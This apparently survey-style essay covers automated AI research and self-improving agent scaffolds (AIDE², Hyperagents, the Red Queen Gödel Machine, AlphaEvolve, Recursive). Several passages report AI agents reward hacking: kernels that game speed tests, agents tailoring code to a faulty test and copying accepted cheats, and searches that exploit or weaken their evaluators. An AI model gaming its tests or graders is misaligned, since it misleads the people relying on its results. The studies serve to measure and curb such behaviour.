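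The head start also shrank with time. After 200 rounds in which the meta agents could keep changing, runs that began with a transferred hyperagent reached a median of 0.640, compared with 0.610 for those that began with the original one, a difference that was not statistically significant. Another experiment avoided the format problem by starting from a published, hand-designed grader. The search raised the grader's accuracy on the full benchmark modestly, from 56.1 to 60.1 per cent, and hardly changed its average error.

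### AIDE² and a human-engineered research agent

The company Weco AI spent two years developing an AI research agent that it uses in production. Srikanth, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Recursive self-improvement of AI research agents*, tested whether an automated search could produce a better one. Their system, AIDE², starts with a simplified relative of that agent and uses two loops:

```
Inner loop:  x(i) = a( x(<i), r_visible(x(<i)) )     until the budget runs out
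Grade:       g(a) = (1/T) × [ r_hidden(x̂₁) + … + r_hidden(x̂_T) ]
Outer loop:  a(k) = A( a(<k), g(a(<k)) )
Keep:        the agent with the highest g so far
```

In the inner loop, a research agent, a, works on a task such as training a model to make better predictions. It writes each solution, x(i), after seeing its earlier solutions, x(<i), and their visible scores. When its budget runs out, it submits one solution, x̂. The agent's grade, g, is the average score of its submissions over T tasks, measured on data it never sees. In the outer loop, another agent, A, reads the earlier research agents and their grades and writes a new version of the research agent, a(k).

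The hidden data affected which rewrites the system rejected. About a quarter of the graded rewrites it rejected had beaten the current best agent on the visible scores but not on the hidden ones. Every agent had the same budget per task.

In the main run, Weco's human-engineered agent, A, made every edit. Each accepted rewrite became the code that A edited next, but it did not replace A. So the run is closer to ADAS, or to the version of the Darwin Gödel Machine in which the starting agent made every change, than to a program that rewrites itself. Srikanth and colleagues call the loop recursive self-improvement because it applies a research agent to research agents of the same general design.

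The run lasted eight days and produced 99 proposed rewrites. AIDE² accepted seven, and the grade rose from 0.703 to 0.778. The human-engineered agent scored 0.749 on the same tasks. Two further runs accepted two and four rewrites. Some rejected proposals missed acceptance by as little as 0.004, less than the usual variation between runs, so luck probably decided some cases. Accepting a rewrite by luck is harmful because every later rewrite builds on it.

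The starting agent always worked on its highest-scoring solution and included the full history of the run in its prompts. The final agent chooses among five general strategies, such as a cautious edit or an aggressive rewrite. It favours those that have worked well but keeps trying the others. Every five steps, it continues from the best solution with a different strategy, in case the current one has stalled. Its prompts contain a short summary instead of the full history. If at least 15 per cent of its attempts have crashed, it also includes up to three recurring error messages.

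Near the end of a typical run, these summaries made the prompts about 7 times shorter on one benchmark and 40 to 50 times shorter on three others. The cost of running a model depends on how much text it reads, so shorter prompts allow more attempts on the same budget.

Srikanth and colleagues then tested the agents on four benchmarks that were not used in the run. ALE-Bench contains optimization problems from programming contests, MLE-Bench contains past machine learning competitions, and FML-Bench contains research code for the agent to improve. In the fourth, based on WeatherBench 2, the agent has to improve a physics-based weather model, a task unlike any of the selection tasks.

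| Agent | ALE-Bench | MLE-Bench | WeatherBench 2 | FML-Bench |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting agent | 1536 ± 33 | 0.678 ± 0.006 | 0.262 ± 0.205 | 15.0 ± 0.9 |
| After the fifth accepted rewrite | 1713 ± 26 | 0.730 ± 0.005 | 0.798 ± 0.003 | 19.7 ± 1.2 |
| After the seventh | 1790 ± 9 | 0.722 ± 0.011 | 0.793 ± 0.005 | 19.9 ± 1.1 |
| Human-engineered agent | 1511 ± 35 | 0.708 ± 0.007 | 0.404 ± 0.193 | 19.6 ± 1.0 |

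The margins are standard errors. The final agent had a higher average than the human-engineered one on all four benchmarks, but its lead is clear only on ALE-Bench and the weather task. It led by about one standard error on MLE-Bench, and the two were about level on FML-Bench. The weather result comes from a single task, but it is striking because both rewritten agents found similar improvements in all three attempts, while the human-engineered agent did so in at most one.

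On ALE-Bench, the simplified starting agent already did as well as the human-engineered one, so the human design was not a strong baseline. The human design was stronger on FML-Bench, where it had outscored six other research agents by small margins. FML-Bench was also the only one of the four benchmarks that limited steps rather than cost. Shorter prompts don't allow extra attempts under a step limit, which may be why the final agent did no better than the human-engineered one there, though it did much better than the agent it started from.

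This is the strongest result for an automatically designed scaffold in these studies, because specialists had developed the competing product for years and the tests were external. The company that ran the experiment also made the competing product, and the comparison leaves out the cost of the eight-day search.

Srikanth and colleagues can't tell which parts of the final agent are responsible for its performance, and some may do nothing. For example, one rule penalizes solutions with suspiciously high scores, but when the researchers replayed it on the held-out runs, it never changed which solution the agent submitted. They expect the agent's complexity to make it harder to build into a product, where an engineer may prefer a slightly weaker design that is easier to maintain.

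#### Less reward hacking

To check whether selection by score had encouraged reward hacking, the researchers tested the agents on a type of task that had not appeared in the run. Each agent had to speed up kernels, the small programs that carry out basic operations on a graphics processor. The agent saw how fast a kernel ran in isolation. The researchers then put the kernel into a program that trains a neural network and measured the speed again.

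A kernel counted as reward hacking if it was more than 2 per cent faster when run by itself, but crashed during training or lost over half of that speed-up. The reward-hacking rate fell from 55 per cent for the starting agent to 39 per cent after the fifth accepted rewrite and 32 per cent after the seventh. The human-engineered agent's rate was 39 per cent.

The test covered 38 combinations of a kernel and a training program, so the rates correspond to about 21, 15 and 12 cases. The drop from the starting agent is substantial, but the lead over the human-engineered agent is about three cases. The definition covers both kernels that exploit the speed test and kernels that work badly inside a larger program, so part of the decline may reflect more reliable code.

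The grade did not measure reward hacking, so the decline was a side effect. Selection on hidden data may have favoured solutions that also work elsewhere. The final agent's prompts include a reminder that a hidden test will decide the score, which could have the same effect. The researchers did not test the rewrites separately, so the cause is unknown.

#### The improved agent as improver

Self-improvement can speed up only if the improved agent is better at improving agents than the one that produced it. Srikanth and colleagues call their check for this the ignition test. They gave the job of A in the outer loop to the agent from the fifth accepted rewrite and, for comparison, to the human-engineered agent. Both edited copies of the same research agent, in three runs of 50 steps each.

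The improved agent averaged a final grade of 0.780, and the human-engineered one averaged 0.782. The improved agent reached its final range after about 20 steps and the human-engineered one after about 40, but individual runs varied too much for the researchers to conclude that the improved agent was faster, and more runs would have been too expensive. The improved agent could clearly do the job, since its rewrites continued to raise the grade.

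This result differs from the transfer test in *Hyperagents*, where the learned procedure did far better than the original. That original was little more than a one-line instruction, while the baseline in AIDE² was an agent that specialists had refined. The two results are compatible if the improver is easy to improve at first and hard to improve later, but three runs on each side are too few to establish this.

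### What stayed fixed

All four systems change the code around a model, but they differ in how much of the process they open to change:

| Part | ADAS | Darwin Gödel Machine | Hyperagents | AIDE² |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prompts and workflow of the agent that does the tasks | Editable | Editable | Editable | Editable |
| Code of the agent that makes the changes | Fixed | Editable | Editable | Fixed in the main run |
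| Step that decides what to change | Fixed | Fixed | Editable | Fixed in the main run |
| Choice of which version to build on | Fixed | Fixed | Fixed in the main experiments | Fixed |
| Tasks and evaluator | Fixed | Fixed | Fixed | Fixed, apart from one repair |
| Model weights | Fixed | Fixed | Fixed | Fixed |

*Hyper Algorithm Design Agent* (2026) calls Hyperagents and a similar system, Gödel Agent, "fully open-ended" because their improvement procedures can be edited. The lower rows of the table show why this is an overstatement. *Hyperagents* says that its results come from fixed tasks and do not establish unlimited or accelerating improvement. The Hyperagents system could edit the rule for choosing parents only in preliminary experiments.

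Because the weights are fixed, a better scaffold can only make better use of what the model can already do. Zhang and colleagues would like future versions to rewrite the code that trains the model, but left this out because training is expensive and complicated. A scaffold's value also depends on the model. On ALE-Bench, the cheap Gemini 3 Flash scored 1858 with the final AIDE² scaffold, while the much stronger Claude Fable 5 scored 1796 with the starting scaffold. On MLE-Bench, the final scaffold made no measurable difference to Fable 5. The ADAS experiments also suggested that stronger models need simpler scaffolds. The best design for GPT-3.5 had an elaborate system for giving feedback on answers, while more advanced models did better with simple feedback and more rounds of revision.

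*Hyperagents* kept the evaluator fixed so that the system could not raise its scores by changing the test. Other systems, such as the Red Queen Gödel Machine, let agents and evaluators evolve together. Even when the evaluator is meant to be fixed, an agent may be able to affect it. In AIDE², one task's hidden scoring script crashed on every test case if any single case failed, and the final agent includes a patch that prevents this. The patch fixed a real fault, but code that can repair a hidden scoring script might also be able to weaken one. The repair may account for part of the rise in the grade, although not for the results on the external benchmarks.

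## Deciding which changes count as improvements

People still chose the tests that scored the self-rewriting agents. The evaluator is the hardest part to hand over to the agents because it catches mistakes in every other part. If an agent gives itself a worse editing tool, its score drops and the search discards that version. But nothing else in the loop would reveal a worse evaluator, and the agent's score may even rise.

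A search also can't select for anything its evaluator doesn't measure. If a test checks only whether a program gives the right answer, a version that runs ten times faster is no more likely to survive than a slower one. Alex Iacob, a doctoral student quoted in the University of Cambridge's *The Red Queen hypothesis*, calls the test "a ceiling the agent cannot climb past".

### When every candidate passes

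*The Red Queen Gödel Machine* (Iacob, Jovanović et al., 2026) describes a search for a program that writes scientific papers. In one version, the same AI reviewer judged the papers throughout the search. By the end it accepted all 75 test papers, although human reviewers had accepted only half of the real papers whose titles and abstracts the program worked from. Once the reviewer was saturated in this way, a better program could no longer score higher than a worse one, so the search had no basis for choosing between them.

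Tests with known answers saturate too. Tabarrok (2026), in *Astra Held Its Ground (Truth)*, describes a set of 50 unpublished problems in theoretical physics, each of which might take a world expert up to a day. GPT-6 Astra answered 49 of them correctly, for under $3 per problem. A better model could answer at most one more correctly, and that difference could be due to luck. Harder problems would make the test useful again, but experts have to write them.

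### When luck looks like progress

Even when an evaluation leaves plenty of room for higher scores, a lucky result can look like an improvement. Suppose an agent has an even chance of solving each of 100 tasks, and an engineer tests 20 identical copies once each and keeps the one with the highest score. That copy will almost certainly score above 50, even though it is no better than the others.

```
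typical error of one score:   √(0.5 × 0.5 / 100) = 5 points
expected best of 20 scores:   50 + 1.87 × 5 ≈ 59%
expected score on a retest:   50%
```

On average, the highest of 20 random draws lies 1.87 typical errors above the mean. The score therefore appears to have risen nine points, although the engineer changed nothing. Statisticians call this the winner's curse, and it can also block later progress. If the search records 59 per cent as the score to beat, a version that really solves 55 per cent of tasks will beat it only about one time in five. Testing every copy ten times would cut the expected best score to about 53 per cent, but would take ten times as much computation.

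*Feedback Over Form* (2026) found this effect in an evolutionary search for ways to combine small language models that write code. The search scored each combination once, on 25 problems per generation, so one lucky solution added four points. When the researchers averaged five runs, scores for the main configurations fell by 5 to 7 per cent. The best combination in these repeated tests did not come from the search with the highest original score.

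The winner's curse is not always so clear. *Found by Search, Broken by a Shortcut* (2026) compared an evolutionary method with random search for designing reward functions, using three random seeds per task during the search and ten fresh ones afterwards. On the fresh seeds, all three evolutionary finalists scored lower, by 0.10 to 0.18, while all three random-search finalists scored higher. The winner's curse can explain only the falls, and the change of seeds may account for some of the movement in both directions.

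Luck can also distort comparisons between search methods. *Evolution or Illusion?* (Oved, Pony and colleagues, 2026) tested three methods on five tasks, varying the number of starts and the run length. On one task, the method that looked worst with a single start was the best with forty. An audit cited in *The Winner's Curse in LLM Self-Improvement Loops* (2026) found that most of 41 papers on self-improving agents had two or more flaws in their evaluations.

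A long search gives noise more chances to do damage. Hambardzumyan, Baldwin and colleagues (2026), in *AIRA2*, measured this with research agents that enter past machine learning competitions. In one version, the agents divided the data and calculated their own scores. In the other, a separate program did the scoring. It gave the agents 80 per cent of the labelled data for training, used 10 per cent to guide the search and kept the last 10 per cent for choosing the final entry. The division never changed, and the agents saw their scores but not the answers. The table shows the average percentage of human competitors that the agents outranked:

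| Scoring | After 24 hours | After 72 hours |
|---|---|---|
| By the agents themselves | 56.8 | 56.3 |
| By a separate program with hidden answers | 71.8 | 76.0 |

When the agents scored their own work, two more days of computing brought no improvement. Earlier researchers had blamed such plateaus on overfitting, in which the agents adapt too closely to the data that guides the search. But when the separate program did the scoring, choosing the final entry with that data worked almost as well as choosing it with untouched data. Hambardzumyan and colleagues conclude that the earlier trouble came from noise, such as lucky divisions of the data and bugs that inflated scores. One bug produced a perfect score whatever the data, and the search made no further progress. Their remedy combined fixed data, hidden answers and separate scoring, so the experiment doesn't isolate the effect of each.

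### Cheating and how it spreads

Agents can also exploit an evaluator's weaknesses, including its noise. In the InnovationEval benchmark, some used reruns to inflate their results. Vaid (2026), in *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, studied how such behaviour spreads between agents. Each agent received a programming problem in which one visible test expected a wrong answer, so any correct program would fail it. Agents were told not to tailor their code to the tests and to report a task they could not complete. An agent that tailored its code to pass the faulty test had cheated.

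Most of the experiments used OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Luna. When its agents worked alone, 7 per cent cheated. Vaid then put agents in teams with a shared file that showed each teammate's previous code, labelled "accepted" if it had passed the visible tests. Of the agents that saw an accepted cheat, 94 per cent cheated, compared with 4 per cent of those that saw only honest work.

Part of the reason seems to be that agents treat acceptance as permission. A single sentence saying that code is accepted if it passes the visible tests led 30 of 68 agents to cheat, though they worked alone and had no example to copy. The file also showed agents a method that worked, which may be why rejecting a cheat gave only partial protection. In one experiment, an AI reviewer approved 1 of 172 cheats, yet 34 per cent of the agents that then saw the cheats copied them. In another, a line saying that an audit had reversed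 the acceptance and penalized the cheater reduced copying from 96 to 68 per cent.

Warnings from honest agents helped most before the cheat had been accepted. Afterwards, 82 per cent of agents cheated despite a warning, compared with 20 per cent when the same cheat carried no label. On a new problem in the same conversation, 70 per cent of agents that had seen an accepted cheat cheated again, compared with 32 per cent of those that had started with an empty file. When a new agent took over with only the first agent's notes, the figures were 39 and 32 per cent, so starting a new conversation removed most of the effect.

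Vaid also built networks of 256 agents, each of which could see the work of six neighbours, and planted one cheater in each network. On the first problem, the share of agents that cheated rose from 11 to 30 per cent over three rounds, but only to 12 per cent when honest agents posted warnings. On a second problem, none of the 3,055 agents cheated, so the spread depends heavily on the task. It also depends on the model, since Claude Opus 5.5 reported the faulty test in all 84 trials where it could see a cheat that had been accepted.

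An evolutionary archive resembles Vaid's shared file, because each new agent may read earlier solutions and their scores. Vaid did not test an evolutionary search, and every task in the study was a programming problem with one faulty test. Still, the results suggest that a search should delete an exploit from its archive rather than just mark it as rejected. Vaid leaves this remedy for future research, but recommends accepting work only after it passes hidden tests. AIDE² already selected its rewrites on hidden data, and its reward-hacking rate fell from 55 to 32 per cent. Recursive's research system has a validation step for its results.

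### The Red Queen Gödel Machine

Hidden tests and repeated runs make a fixed evaluator more reliable, but they don't stop it from saturating. The Red Queen Gödel Machine instead replaces its evaluator during the search. Its name refers to the Red Queen in *Through the Looking-Glass*, who has to keep running to stay in the same place, and to the biological hypothesis that species must keep adapting because their competitors do.

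Each candidate in the archive is a workspace containing agents that do the job, such as a paper writer, and evaluators, such as a paper reviewer. It also contains a meta agent that can edit all of them. People supply the anchor, a set of examples with known verdicts. For reviewing, the examples are papers with real accept or reject decisions.

```
repeat until the budget runs out:
    freeze:   choose one evaluator and keep it unchanged
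    search:   create and edit workspaces
              score their task agents with the frozen evaluator
              score their new evaluators on the anchor
    replace:  if a new evaluator does better on the anchor,
              use it from now on and delete every score
              that depended on the old one
```

If the search didn't delete the old scores, it could rank a mediocre writer above a good one. A lenient reviewer might have accepted nine of the mediocre writer's ten papers, while its stricter successor accepts five of the good writer's ten. When Iacob and colleagues kept the old scores, the search went on returning to the same candidates and evaluators stopped being replaced.

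The system also guards against evaluators that score well by luck. It ranks each one by a cautious estimate of its accuracy, the level that its true accuracy has a 95 per cent probability of exceeding. An evaluator that judges 9 of 10 examples correctly gets about 0.64, and one that judges 80 of 100 correctly gets about 0.73, so the second ranks higher despite its lower raw score.

Replacements can happen only after 1, 2, 4, 8 evaluations and so on, which limits how much old work the system has to score again. In a run of 12,288 evaluations, the last opportunity comes after 8,192. Even if the system made a replacement at every opportunity and repeated all earlier evaluations each time, the repeats would total 16,383. Allowing a replacement after every evaluation could require tens of millions of repeats.

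The researchers compared this system with a version of Hyperagents that used a more efficient search and never changed its evaluator:

| Job and held-out measure | Fixed evaluation | Changing evaluation | Tokens used to find the best agent (fixed, changing) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Software engineering, tasks solved | 75.0% | 82.1% | 429 million, 587 million |
| Paper writing, acceptance by four AI reviewers | 21.8% | 40.5% | 43 million, 222 million |
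| Proof writing, grade out of 7 | 3.73 | 4.33 | 22 million, 88 million |
| Robot reward design, height reached in metres | 0.306 | 0.365 | 48 million, 54 million |

In the software test, the new system solved 23 of 28 tasks and the older one solved 21, with only one search per method. On the Polyglot benchmark, the new system led by three tasks out of 166, although it used fewer tokens. Neither result is strong evidence that the changing evaluator caused the improvement. In the robot test, the walking task became harder during the search while the scoring rule stayed largely the same. All five of these searches produced rewards that made the robot jump, compared with three of five without the harder tasks.

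The paper-writing gain is much larger, and most of it remained when costs were nearly equal, with 38.8 per cent of papers accepted. But only AI reviewers read the papers, so the result shows that the writer became better at satisfying them, and it may not have done better science. In proof writing, one of the three graders had evolved alongside the prover. The other two gave the prover 4.03, about the same as the 4.08 they gave a human-engineered system.

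AI judges have weaknesses that a search can exploit. Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes about AI, describes GPT-6.2 Astra as "very good at going after what an AI grader will regard highly" in *Astra 6.2's Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb* (2026). In Iacob and colleagues' experiment, the search with a fixed evaluation produced a reviewer that accepted AI-written papers 1.4 to 1.9 times as often as human ones. To counter this, whenever the Red Queen system replaced a reviewer, it collected the AI-written papers that reviewer had accepted and rewarded new reviewers for rejecting them. The resulting reviewer accepted 32 per cent of human papers and about 30 per cent of AI-written ones. Its accuracy on human papers was 80 per cent, compared with 88 per cent for the more lenient reviewer. The method assumes that the collected papers are bad, so it could reward a reviewer for rejecting an excellent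 one.

A full software search with the changing evaluator used 2.9 billion tokens, compared with 2.5 billion for the fixed version. Most of these tokens went on testing candidates rather than creating them. In the paper-reviewing task, using a cheaper open model for the tests cut the cost about 13-fold with almost no loss of accuracy. Nic Lane, a co-author, called this "a narrow result" in the University of Cambridge article.

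People still ultimately decide what counts as an improvement, because the anchor contains their verdicts. Iacob and colleagues acknowledge that a weak anchor lets evaluators drift, while a good one limits them to its standard. The method gets more use out of human verdicts, but it still needs a field where people have already made many.

### Goals without a score

Raileanu argues that this shortage of reliable verdicts is the main obstacle to automated discovery. Air Street Press' *Beyond hill climbing* (2026) reports a talk in which Raileanu proposed combining reinforcement learning, searches for novelty, and training on many research tasks. All three need something to reward, and Raileanu said the key is having "the right signal." The rules of Go define winning, so AlphaGo could find a move in its match against the champion Lee Sedol that no human would have played. In science, much of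 the work is deciding what counts as progress on an open question.

Stepping stones are the hardest changes to judge. Engineers developed the vacuum tube, for example, to amplify radio signals, and it later made electronic computers possible. Raileanu's temporary solution is to let a language model judge what people would find interesting, as OMNI does. According to the article, research agents improve quickly at first and then level off, while human experts keep improving, but better search or stronger models might also raise that plateau.

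In *TASTE*, Baig, Joren and Benton (2026) tested whether models can supply the missing judgement for AI safety research. Claude Opus 4.6 wrote research proposals, and experienced researchers scored them from 1 to 5, discussed their disagreements in pairs and revised their scores. The benchmark keeps only 92 pairs of proposals, for which the researchers felt strongly confident and the scores differed by at least two points. The best model, Claude Fable 5, chose the preferred proposal in 60 per cent of pairs, compared with 50 per cent for guessing. Baig and colleagues estimate that human researchers would reach 77 per cent.

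Each model's score has a margin of error of about ten points, so even the best result is barely distinguishable from guessing. Models that do well on general agent benchmarks don't seem to do better here. Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol were among the leaders on those benchmarks but scored near chance. One LessWrong reader of *TASTE* objected that the researchers had spent only about ten minutes on each proposal and that Fable had used little text and no web search. More effort might raise both the researchers' and Fable's scores. The labels also reflect researchers' preferences, and nobody carried out the research to see which proposals worked.

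In *IdeaTaste*, Zhong, Xu and colleagues (2026) gave six models the literature up to 2025 and compared more than 90,000 of their proposals with what researchers published in 2026. The models matched the broad directions of human research but fell far behind on concrete approaches. This comparison avoids relying on quick opinions, but it measures resemblance to human research, so an excellent idea that nobody else had would score badly.

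People who expect rapid automation can reply that much of AI development needs little judgement of this kind. A program can measure how fast a kernel runs, how well a model predicts text or how much a training run costs, and many small gains on such targets could add up to rapid progress. Some of the best evidence for this view comes from *TasteVal* (Sherburn, 2026), in which models designed experiments and interpreted the results on eight research tasks with a fixed problem and score, while a separate agent wrote the code. The best human expert needed an estimated 2.3 times as much experimental computing as Claude Opus 5.5 to reach the same score (95 per cent confidence interval 1.15 to 4.37), and the expert's runs cost about 30 times as much. Sherburn deliberately left out the choice of problem, which is the part Raileanu considers unsolved.

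TASTE and TasteVal are therefore compatible, and the disagreement is about how much of AI development resembles each. A target that is easy to measure may also stand in for one that matters more but is harder to measure. For example, a search may rank architectures by tests on small models, and the ranking may change at full size. In *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, Hong (2026) tested six models on real tasks from the research group Epoch AI. None met the group's standard for an employee, not even the two that lead its index of benchmark scores.

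## Automated research on fixed targets

Some problems in AI development have a score that people already trust, such as how fast a program runs or how well a small model predicts text. Language models can now do research on these problems in a loop, sometimes for days without human help. They propose an idea, write the code, run an experiment, check the result and use it to choose the next idea.

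### One change through the loop

The simplest widely used version is autoresearch, a small set of files that the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy released in early 2026. A coding agent tries to make a small language model predict text better. The agent may edit only one file, which contains the model's architecture, optimizer and training settings, according to the blog techntrek (2026). It can't install new software or change the code that loads the data and measures the score. Every training run stops after five minutes on one GPU, so the agent can try about 12 changes an hour, or 100 overnight.

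The score is bits per byte, the average number of bits needed to encode each byte of unseen text using the model's predictions, so lower is better. Counting per byte keeps scores comparable if the agent changes how the model divides text into tokens.

```
repeat:
    idea:        propose a change to the training file
    code:        edit the file
    experiment:  train the model for five minutes
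    check:       measure bits per byte on unseen text
    keep the edit if the score fell, otherwise undo it
```

The software company Red Hat (2026) left Claude running this loop on an H100 GPU for more than 20 hours, and it completed 198 experiments. The original program fitted 943 training steps into five minutes and scored 0.9951. It processed examples in batches of 128 and added up the results of several batches before changing the model's weights. One of the agent's ideas was to use batches of 96 and change the weights after each one. Each step then used fewer examples, which made its change to the weights less reliable, but many more steps fitted into the five minutes. The agent found that, with training time fixed, the number of steps mattered most.

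This finding depends partly on the five-minute limit. Without it, extra steps would not worsen the score, and larger batches might do better. Hardware also affects the score. On an older A100 GPU, the same original program completed only 384 steps and scored 1.1044, so scores from different GPUs are not comparable.

### FunSearch and AlphaEvolve

Program search with language models goes back to FunSearch, which Google DeepMind presented in 2023. FunSearch asked a language model to write a short function, ran and scored it, and showed the model earlier functions when asking for the next one. DeepMind used it to construct new mathematical objects and to find rules of thumb for algorithms that must make decisions as data arrives. Its successor, AlphaEvolve, works on much larger programs. Novikov, Vũ and colleagues (2025), in *AlphaEvolve*, compare the two:

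| | FunSearch | AlphaEvolve |
|---|---|---|
| Code it rewrites | One Python function of up to 10–20 lines | A whole file, up to hundreds of lines, in any language |
| Proposals needed from the language model | Millions | Thousands |
| Time available to test a program | Up to 20 minutes on one processor | Hours, on many chips at once |
| Effect of a stronger language model | None | Better results |

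AlphaEvolve keeps its programs in an archive and builds new ones from them:

```
repeat:
    parent, others = programs chosen from the archive
    prompt = instructions, these programs and their scores
    edit   = changes that a language model proposes
    child  = the parent with the edit applied
    score the child with the evaluator
    add the child and its scores to the archive
```

Novikov and colleagues illustrate this with a program that trains an image classifier. The prompt contains the current program, which is 86.2 per cent accurate, and an earlier one that reached 79.6 per cent. The language model describes the network as too small and proposes enlarging it from three blocks to six and replacing the Adam optimizer with AdamW. It writes each change as a piece of existing code and its replacement. The evaluator then trains and tests the new network. Because the model made both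 changes at once, it is impossible to tell from the new score which of them helped.

To save compute, users can have AlphaEvolve try each program on easy tests first and run the compute-heavy tests only if the program does well. A fast model supplies most of the proposals, and a stronger model occasionally supplies better ones.

DeepMind tried AlphaEvolve on more than 50 open problems in mathematics. It matched the best known result on about 75 per cent of them and beat it on about 20 per cent. It also found a way to multiply two 4 × 4 complex matrices with 48 multiplications. The school method needs 64, and a method Volker Strassen published in 1969 needs 49. The saving compounds when a computer divides a large matrix into blocks and repeats the procedure inside each block. For matrices with 1,024 rows, five rounds would take about 10 per cent fewer multiplications than Strassen's method.

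#### Savings in Google's own computing

The savings in Google's data centres came from more ordinary improvements listed in Google DeepMind's *AlphaEvolve* (2025). One is a new rule for assigning jobs to machines, which recovers an average of 0.7 per cent of Google's computing capacity worldwide. Google had used the rule for over a year when the paper appeared.

AlphaEvolve also found a better way to divide up large matrix multiplications in a kernel used to train Gemini, the family of models that AlphaEvolve itself runs on. This made the kernel 23 per cent faster but cut Gemini's total training time by only 1 per cent, which implies that the kernel had taken up about 5 per cent of that time. The search took days, whereas experts usually need weeks for such work. A separate search made one version of FlashAttention, a kernel that Transformers use, up to 32.5 per cent faster.

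The figures come from Google, but they are good evidence that the method is useful, because Google uses the code at a scale where small gains are worth a lot of money.

By May 2026, Google engineers regularly used AlphaEvolve to help design the company's next AI chips, according to Google DeepMind's *AlphaEvolve* (2026). In two days it found better rules for what to keep in a computer's cache, a job that had taken people months. It also cut the extra data that Google's Spanner database writes to storage by 20 per cent. Outside Google, the payments company Klarna used it to double the training speed of one of its largest Transformers, and FM Logistic used it to improve its routes by 10.4 per cent. Google DeepMind selected these as AlphaEvolve's most significant results, so they don't show how often it fails.

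The method doesn't depend on Google's models. *CodeEvolve*, an open-source system, matched or beat AlphaEvolve's published results on five of nine benchmarks, although the two systems may have had different budgets.

#### Choosing what to search for

People still specify the problem that AlphaEvolve works on. They supply a starting program, mark the parts it may change and write the evaluator. They also decide whether to search for a solution directly or for a program that searches for one. Novikov and colleagues suspect that a short program that builds the solution works better for highly symmetrical problems, and that a custom search program works better for others. Gideoni and colleagues restated a problem in mathematical analysis and found that choices like these can matter more than the search.

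DeepMind set up most of its mathematical experiments within hours, since mathematicians had already defined those problems exactly. Setup can take much longer when the goal is less clear. In *Intentmaking and Sensemaking* (2026), a study of how people work with AlphaEvolve, experts spent many months discovering constraints they had not thought to state and adjusting the rewards until the system produced valid solutions. Google Cloud makes the customer responsible for the evaluator, according to *Logical flow and architecture of the Cloud AlphaEvolve agent*.

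### Recursive's results

Recursive applied its own research system to three existing benchmarks. The system runs many lines of research at once, combines promising ones, and checks each result for reward hacking and luck before counting it as progress. Recursive's *First Steps Toward Automated AI Research* (2026), published on 11 June, gives the results:

| Benchmark | Measure | Previous best | Recursive |
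|---|---|---|---|
| NanoChat autoresearch | Bits per byte after five minutes of training on one GPU | 0.9372 | 0.9109 |
| NanoGPT speedrun | Seconds needed to train a small language model to a set standard | 79.7 | 77.5 |
| SOL-ExecBench | Average score on 235 GPU kernels | 0.699 | 0.754 |

The first benchmark is Karpathy's autoresearch task. The previous best came from autoresearch@home, a public project in which several dozen people and hundreds of their agents had improved the same program. Recursive's model would compress a million bytes of text to 114,000 bytes, compared with roughly 117,000 for the project's model. In training, Recursive's program also matched the result of Karpathy's original overnight run about 1.3 times faster than the autoresearch@home program did.

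Recursive compared the two programs on the same type of GPU, averaged each score over ten random seeds, and removed minor reward hacks from the community's program. The gap is therefore unlikely to be due to luck. But the same measure guided the search, so the reported score isn't a held-out test. The five-minute limit also applies to each training run, not to the search.

People had already set 83 records on the NanoGPT speedrun, often with AI help, so little easy progress remained. Recursive cut the time by 2.2 seconds, or 2.8 per cent, a gain at least as large as recent human ones, according to the slides for Socher's (2026) July talk, also called *First Steps Toward Automated AI Research*. Recursive's code repository gives a slightly different time of 77.3 seconds. The official timing was still pending when the conference published its notes on the talk.

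Saving two seconds matters only if the same changes speed up larger runs. A 2.8 per cent saving would shorten a 30-day training run by about 20 hours, but a trick that helps a model trained in 80 seconds may not help a large one. Some tricks do carry over, such as the hand-designed optimizer Muon, which set early records in this competition and later worked on models with 72 billion weights.

SOL-ExecBench scores a kernel 0.5 if it matches the speed of an optimized PyTorch version and 1.0 if it reaches the estimated limit of the hardware. Recursive closed 18 per cent of the remaining distance to that limit. Its average lead over the best previous entry was only 0.015 in one category of kernels and 0.087 in another. Socher said that nobody on the team specialized in writing kernels, and that NVIDIA helped check theirs for reward hacks. A faster kernel speeds up training only in proportion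 to the share of training time spent running it, as AlphaEvolve's 23 per cent gain showed.

#### New ideas and remembered ones

One of the largest gains on the autoresearch task came from giving the model tables of learned information about pairs and triples of neighbouring tokens. The model can look up information about a common phrase such as "New York" instead of working it out from the separate words. Because there are far too many combinations to list, several combinations share each entry, and the model learns how much weight to give the information it retrieves. Socher called this a truly novel idea and contrasted it with merely tuning settings. It did go beyond tuning, but according to the conference's notes, Recursive's own report connects it to existing techniques.

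Karpathy's program already contained many good design decisions, so Recursive also ran its system from a plain Transformer trained with AdamW. The score fell from 1.059 to 0.9344, slightly better than the community's 0.9372. Recursive says this "does not necessarily prove independent rediscovery", because the language models it used may already have learned many public techniques, including the community's own. The run does show that the system can select and combine enough techniques to build a competitive program from a weak start. The search that started from Karpathy's program reached 0.9109, so a good human starting point may have improved the score by nearly as much as Recursive's whole lead over the community.

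Prime Intellect's *Measuring Autonomous AI Research* describes a test in which agents had no internet access. The company ran 153 searches with 18 models on another version of the speedrun, which counts training steps instead of seconds. The agents began with a program that needed 3,290 steps, and the human record was 2,600. To claim a record, an agent had to train the model eight times on fixed seeds and beat the target by a margin that luck would produce only about once in a thousand attempts. The table shows the best run for some of the models:

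| Model | Steps needed after 24 hours of research | Best result | Length of the run in days | Share of the gap to the human record closed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5 | 3,010 | 2,726 | 8.7 | 81.7% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 3,045 | 2,920 | 2.9 | 53.6% |
| Kimi K3 | 3,125 | 2,930 | 3.6 | 52.2% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 3,160 | 3,042 | 6.1 | 35.9% |
| GPT-5.5 | 3,234 | 3,234 | 1.1 | 8.1% |

Fable's lead over Opus was small after one day, and its best run then continued for three times as long. But GPT-5.6 Sol also ran for six days and made much less progress, so time alone doesn't explain the differences.

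None of the runs produced a fundamentally new method. Most models had similar ideas, but the stronger models tested them better. Weaker models rejected a whole approach after one unlucky run or a bug in their own code. Stronger models repeated experiments with borderline results and returned to rejected ideas after other parts of the program had changed. When Fable could no longer find single changes that helped, it tried pairs of changes that made the program worse individually but better together.

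### The AI Scientist

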